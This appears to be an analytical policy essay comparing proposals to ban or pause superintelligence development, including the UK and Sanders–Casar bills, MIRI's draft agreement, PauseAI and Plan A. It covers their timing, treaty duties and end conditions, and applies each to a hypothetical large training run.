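| Plan | Binds on the first day | Waits for national officials | Waits for other countries | What ends it |
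|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Prohibitions | Licences | International institutions | Aims to last 20 years |
| UK draft bill | Ban on ASI | Limits on precursors | Nothing | Repeal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban on ASI, pause on advanced AI | Charters and approvals | Nothing | Ban: repeal. Pause: new department is ready |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Executive pause | Licensing, within about a year | Shared caps | Pause may end if others refuse to join |
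| MIRI agreement | Nothing | Preparations | All prohibitions | Evidence that ASI would be safe |
| PauseAI proposal | Nothing | National pause, if adopted | Global pause | Safety and democratic control |
| Plan A | Nothing | Preparations | Slowdown | Gradual, as safety improves |

### Waiting for regulations

Under ControlAI's British draft, the ban on developing, deploying or operating ASI would take effect three months after Royal Assent. Most of the other measures would depend on the Home Secretary. Compute, the four dangerous skills and automated AI research would count as precursors only once the Home Secretary specifies them in regulations. The draft requires these regulations but sets no deadline for them, whereas it allows six months for the whistle-blowing rules and the emergency plans.

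Until the regulations exist, section 14 forbids no research, cloud companies have nothing to report, and a court cannot presume that a model's growing skill at hacking created a substantial risk. The London laboratory whose agents spent six weeks designing training methods could still face the main charge of developing ASI, but prosecutors could not use the easier charge of automated research.

A diligent Home Secretary could avoid this gap. Ministers can generally make regulations after an Act has passed but before it comes into force, and regulations of this kind normally take effect 21 days after they reach Parliament. The draft sets most of the list of precursors, so three months should be enough to finish it. The precautions for developers would take longer because the Home Secretary must first publish an assessment of the dangers. A Home Secretary who disliked the Act could delay the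 regulations, and campaigners would then have to ask a court to order them.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, delay would prolong the pause, which starts at once and, as Stan reports, lasts until the new department is ready. The pause could easily last for years, because an American agency must usually propose a rule, collect public comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. American AI companies would therefore want the department to work quickly, whereas British companies would benefit from delay by the Home Secretary.

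The American pause also gives companies no time to prepare. A laboratory halfway through a large training run would presumably have to stop, since the published descriptions include no exemption for work under way. Britain's three months would be easier on companies, but a laboratory with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3×10^26 FLOP in that time. It could rush to finish a model before the law applied, and prosecutors could not later charge it for that work.

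Aguirre's timetable begins with a pause requested by the executive branch, which can act faster than Congress. While officials set up the licensing system, the government would press other countries to take similar steps and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Neither bill has a condition like this. A president could begin or end such a pause within days.

*A Narrow Path* proposes immediate national prohibitions. In ControlAI's American version, the president would have to nominate commissioners and the Senate would have to confirm them before anyone could issue a training licence. If Congress made licences compulsory from the first day, nobody could lawfully begin a large run until the commission opened, which would amount to a pause. If the requirement began only when the commission opened, companies could train without a licence until then.

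### Duties to negotiate

Both bills would oblige the government to seek a treaty, but neither makes the domestic ban depend on getting one. Section 32 of the British draft requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition of ASI, with inspections and limits on precursors. The treaty should also let its members take measures to induce other countries to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined.

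Under section 33, the Home Secretary must convene or co-convene at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year. The government must engage with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It may choose which other governments to approach, so it could satisfy this section without speaking to China, even though the goal is a worldwide ban and China has the second-largest AI industry.

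The Home Secretary must also report to Parliament every year on foreign AI development and the progress of negotiations. The first report must set out Britain's negotiating objectives and assess where it might pursue them, which would at least force the government to decide what it wanted.

Apart from the meetings and reports, these duties are probably unenforceable. The draft's purpose clause mentions "demonstrable progress" towards an agreement, but section 32 requires only that the Home Secretary seek one. British judges are reluctant to supervise foreign policy, and a government could comply by hosting two conferences a year, even if they made no progress. The draft also gives the task to the Home Secretary, although the Foreign Office usually leads on treaties.

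The American bill would have the new AI department work with the State Department on agreements to ban ASI, according to Roll Call. Sanders and Casar's summary combines these agreements with export controls, which could put some pressure on countries that stayed out. The Constitution leaves treaty negotiations to the president, so Congress can tell a department to seek a deal but cannot make an unwilling president reach one.

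Sanders and Casar released their text during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits including a ban on superintelligence. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. A president with that view would probably treat a duty to negotiate as a formality.

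### Building the Off Switch first

MIRI's researchers want governments to build the Off Switch first and halt AI development later, if they find the political will. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that people who disagree about whether to stop AI should still be able to agree that stopping it ought to be possible.

To have an Off Switch, a country would need a register of chips, the legal authority to stop a training run, experts who can test a model, and officials who have rehearsed a shutdown. One country's Off Switch would stop only the projects within its reach, so Barnett and Scher want other countries to build compatible ones.

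They compare this approach with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government would race to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies and few rules. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries would hold back AI by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. The table gives their own ratings of the risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
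|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The low ratings in the top row are for the Off Switch and the halt combined. An Off Switch that nobody used would leave the risk of losing control about the same as under Light-Touch, though it would give governments better information. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their favoured scenario is difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy, because someone would still have to work out how to make advanced AI safe.

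MIRI's draft agreement includes a list of measures that governments could begin today. The domestic ones are modest:

- AI companies would confidentially tell key officials about important developments.
- A government team would assess models against a standard framework and identify milestones in AI development, with a plan ready before developers reached each one.
- A White House body would coordinate strategy, and an agency would study the consequences of automated AI research for national security.
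- Officials would prepare responses to particular kinds of AI incident.

Other steps would prepare for inspections by foreign governments. A country could fund research on tamper-resistant chips, practise finding data centres by satellite, and share the locations of its own large sites. It would also avoid building secret sites, because a rival that suspected one would have little reason to trust the register. The United States and China could set up hotlines for AI emergencies and agree on how to test whether openly released models can help with biological weapons.

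Almost none of the first-phase measures would stop a company from training a model. Their main political advantage is that a legislature could therefore pass most of them without first deciding whether superintelligence is likely to kill everyone.

The agreement's drafters also outline a six-stage route from these preparations to a halt, without dates. They describe the route as hypothetical and not a recommendation.

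| Stage | What happens | Limits on training? |
|---|---|---|
| One | The US and China make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips | No |
| Two | They exchange confidential reports and give notice of major training runs | No |
| Three | They negotiate limits and test ways to check chip use | Under negotiation |
| Four | The full agreement takes effect | Yes |
| Five | The world works on making ASI safe | Yes |
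| Six | The world develops ASI safely | Relaxed |

In stage one, both governments would also promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The drafters see this promise as building on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The stage-two reports would cover each important system's purpose, abilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms.

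Scher and colleagues doubt there is enough time for the staged approach, but they propose it because governments are not yet willing to sign the full agreement. They warn that delay makes it more likely that chips will spread, that China and others will build their own supply chains, and that AI will start speeding up its own development. Any of these would make a later halt harder to verify. They would rather have the halt as soon as governments are willing to sign.

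### A pause or a managed slowdown

PauseAI wants the United States in particular to pause without waiting for a treaty, because most of the leading companies are there. The pause it proposes would last until people know how to build powerful AI safely and keep it under democratic control. Democratic control is a political condition, so the pause could continue even after scientists had solved the technical problem.

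Plan A would slow AI development without stopping it. In Greenblatt's outline, a strong international agreement would largely end the race, and developers would spend perhaps ten years moving cautiously through the most dangerous range of abilities while investing heavily in safety. They would keep building more capable systems and could use each generation to help study the next.

The disagreement with MIRI is about whether moderately powerful AI can safely help to control more powerful AI. If it can, a slow advance produces better tools and evidence for safety research, which a halt would postpone. If it cannot, each new generation adds to the danger, and developers may not recognise when to stop. A managed slowdown is also harder to inspect than a halt, because inspectors must repeatedly decide whether each advance is safe enough instead of only finding training runs that are too large.

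A single country could make the same preparations for either plan. Both need chip registers and a way to check what large data centres are doing, so a legislature could fund these now and choose between the plans later.

### How the restrictions would end

Neither bill's ban has an expiry date. If scientists worked out how to control superintelligence, a company that wanted to build it would have to persuade Parliament or Congress to change the law. An expiry date would make this easier, but it would also give opponents of the ban a date to wait for. The 1994 US ban on large-capacity magazines expired after ten years because Congress did not renew it.

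Many supporters of a ban have conditions in mind for ending it. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The MIRI agreement would also last as long as the danger does. Its drafters suggest several possible conditions for lifting it, including a field of safety research with years of success, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

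They prefer a long halt because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Governments could end a long halt early if the problem turned out to be easy. Extending a five-year pause would be harder, because companies would have spent those years preparing to resume and every government would have to agree again.

The more likely threat to a treaty is that a member leaves. Under MIRI's agreement, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and could still face sanctions or stronger action if it then worked towards ASI. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it stop. MIRI mentions a stronger option that it left out of the draft, in which the United States and China would install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips there. A government might well fear such a switch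 more than the risk of the other side withdrawing.

### Whether one country should act before a treaty

Supporters of acting first argue that the danger is already inside the country. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Cappelletti reports that he also told the Associated Press "it doesn't take a genius" to say AI should slow down. On this view, a government should stop its own companies from endangering its citizens whatever other countries do, just as it would shut down an unsafe reactor.

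A treaty also needs national rules that work. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took 18 months to pass the necessary law and the Commerce Department took another 14 to write the regulations, so the country could not submit its chemical industry declarations until 2000. A three-year delay would be very long for AI, since MIRI's proposed agreement gives governments only 120 days to find their chips. A country that already had a register of chips could start inspections almost immediately.

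The main argument for waiting for a treaty is that rivals would otherwise continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover every country.

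The value of a six-month delay depends on what one thinks would happen without the pause. Suppose American companies would otherwise build an uncontrollable system in 24 months, and Chinese companies are six months behind and moving at the same speed. If the American companies stop, the Chinese companies would build the system in 30 months, and they might take longer because they would no longer have American models to copy. Someone who believes that such a system would kill everyone, regardless of who built it, would see the pause as giving up nothing that matters and gaining some time to negotiate.

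People who think that American companies would probably control their system, or that losing to China is the worse outcome, see the same pause as giving up a lead for nothing. Trump's statement that whoever wins superintelligence wins follows from the second view. Much of the argument about acting first is therefore about whether anyone can control superintelligence, which evidence about Chinese progress will not settle.

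Six months is also short compared with most arms negotiations. The first strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted about 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972. A domestic pause would need help from export controls to hold China back for that long. If the country instead waited for a treaty before pausing, and the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold each year, that compute would grow about 30 to 55 times during 30 months of talks.

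Countries that acted first have had mixed results. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-damaging chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, which gave its companies a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. His decision helped bring about a treaty in 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated with a huge secret programme. The biological weapons case is closer to superintelligence because the weapon offered a military advantage and the treaty had no inspections. It suggests that one country's restraint can help produce an agreement but cannot replace verification.

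Another argument for waiting is that a weak first step may use up the public support for a strong one. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Public concern faded as the fallout declined, and the nuclear powers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, mostly underground. Countries did not adopt a full test ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, began by halving the use of the worst chemicals, and within three years governments had agreed to phase them out completely, partly because scientists had found clear evidence of harm and companies had developed substitutes.

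This objection applies more to MIRI's early stages than to either bill's ban. A government could declare its good intentions, open a hotline and present the problem as solved. The same could happen with the British draft if Parliament passed the ban and the Home Secretary never made the regulations. The objection applies less to the Sanders–Casar bill because its strongest measure comes first.

Some critics of the American bill, Steinhauser among them, want a deal with China. The bill would pursue both, starting the pause immediately while diplomats seek a treaty. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an urgent agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement would be much less than a ban, though inspections would help enforce one.

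Congress could reconcile these positions by requiring companies to register their chips and report large training runs now, which would not give up any American lead, and making the pause depend on China's taking similar steps. Aguirre's conditional pause is similar. However, delaying the pause is more dangerous than delaying registration and reporting, and making it depend on China lets either the American or the Chinese government prevent it.

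### A large training run with no treaty in force

An American laboratory is about to start a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which would take about a month. All its staff and computers are in the United States, and no treaty is in force. If one of the plans had become law, the laboratory's position would be as follows.

| Plan | Could the run start? |
|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, US version | Only with a licence |
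| UK draft bill | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, during the pause | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, after the pause | Only with a charter and a development plan |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Yes, unless it is likely to produce AGI |
| MIRI agreement and book treaty | Yes |
| PauseAI proposal | Yes, unless the US has paused on its own |
| Plan A | Yes |

Under ControlAI's American proposal, the training run is ten times the licensing threshold, and the data centre would need a compute licence as well. The laboratory would also have to show that it was not using one AI to improve another, so it might have to stop using its coding agents on the project.

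ControlAI's British draft would not apply, because it exempts work done wholly abroad. British officials who thought the run might produce ASI could not stop it, but they could warn Washington and prepare their own hospitals and power networks.

During the Sanders–Casar pause, the laboratory's managers would risk prison if they started the full run. They could still train a model just under the 10^25 threshold, which would take less than three days on the same chips. Once the pause ended, they could start the full run with the department's permission.

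Aguirre's executive pause would not affect the run, because the run is a tenth of his cap. Once his licensing system was operating, the laboratory would have to register the run. It would also need an approved safety plan if the model was likely to be AGI by his definition, and a frontier laboratory in late 2026 would find it hard to deny that likelihood.

Without a treaty, MIRI's plan would not forbid the run. In a country with an Off Switch, officials would know where the chips were and roughly what the laboratory was doing with them. If the United States and China had reached stage two, the US government would have told China about the run in advance. The US government could use its new powers to order the laboratory to stop, but the plan would not require it to.

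PauseAI would want the American government to forbid the run immediately, because the run is ten times larger than any PauseAI would allow without a guarantee of safety. Plan A would leave the decision to the laboratory until governments reached an agreement, although officials might already be collecting information about the run.

The order of steps would matter most if a treaty took effect while the chips were running. The laboratory would pass MIRI's training cap after about seven hours. If the treaty took effect halfway through the month, the laboratory would have to stop, but it would already have a model trained with 50 times the computation the cap allows. It could probably keep using the model under supervision. Under the limit on further training, it could train the model for another 42 minutes on the same chips.
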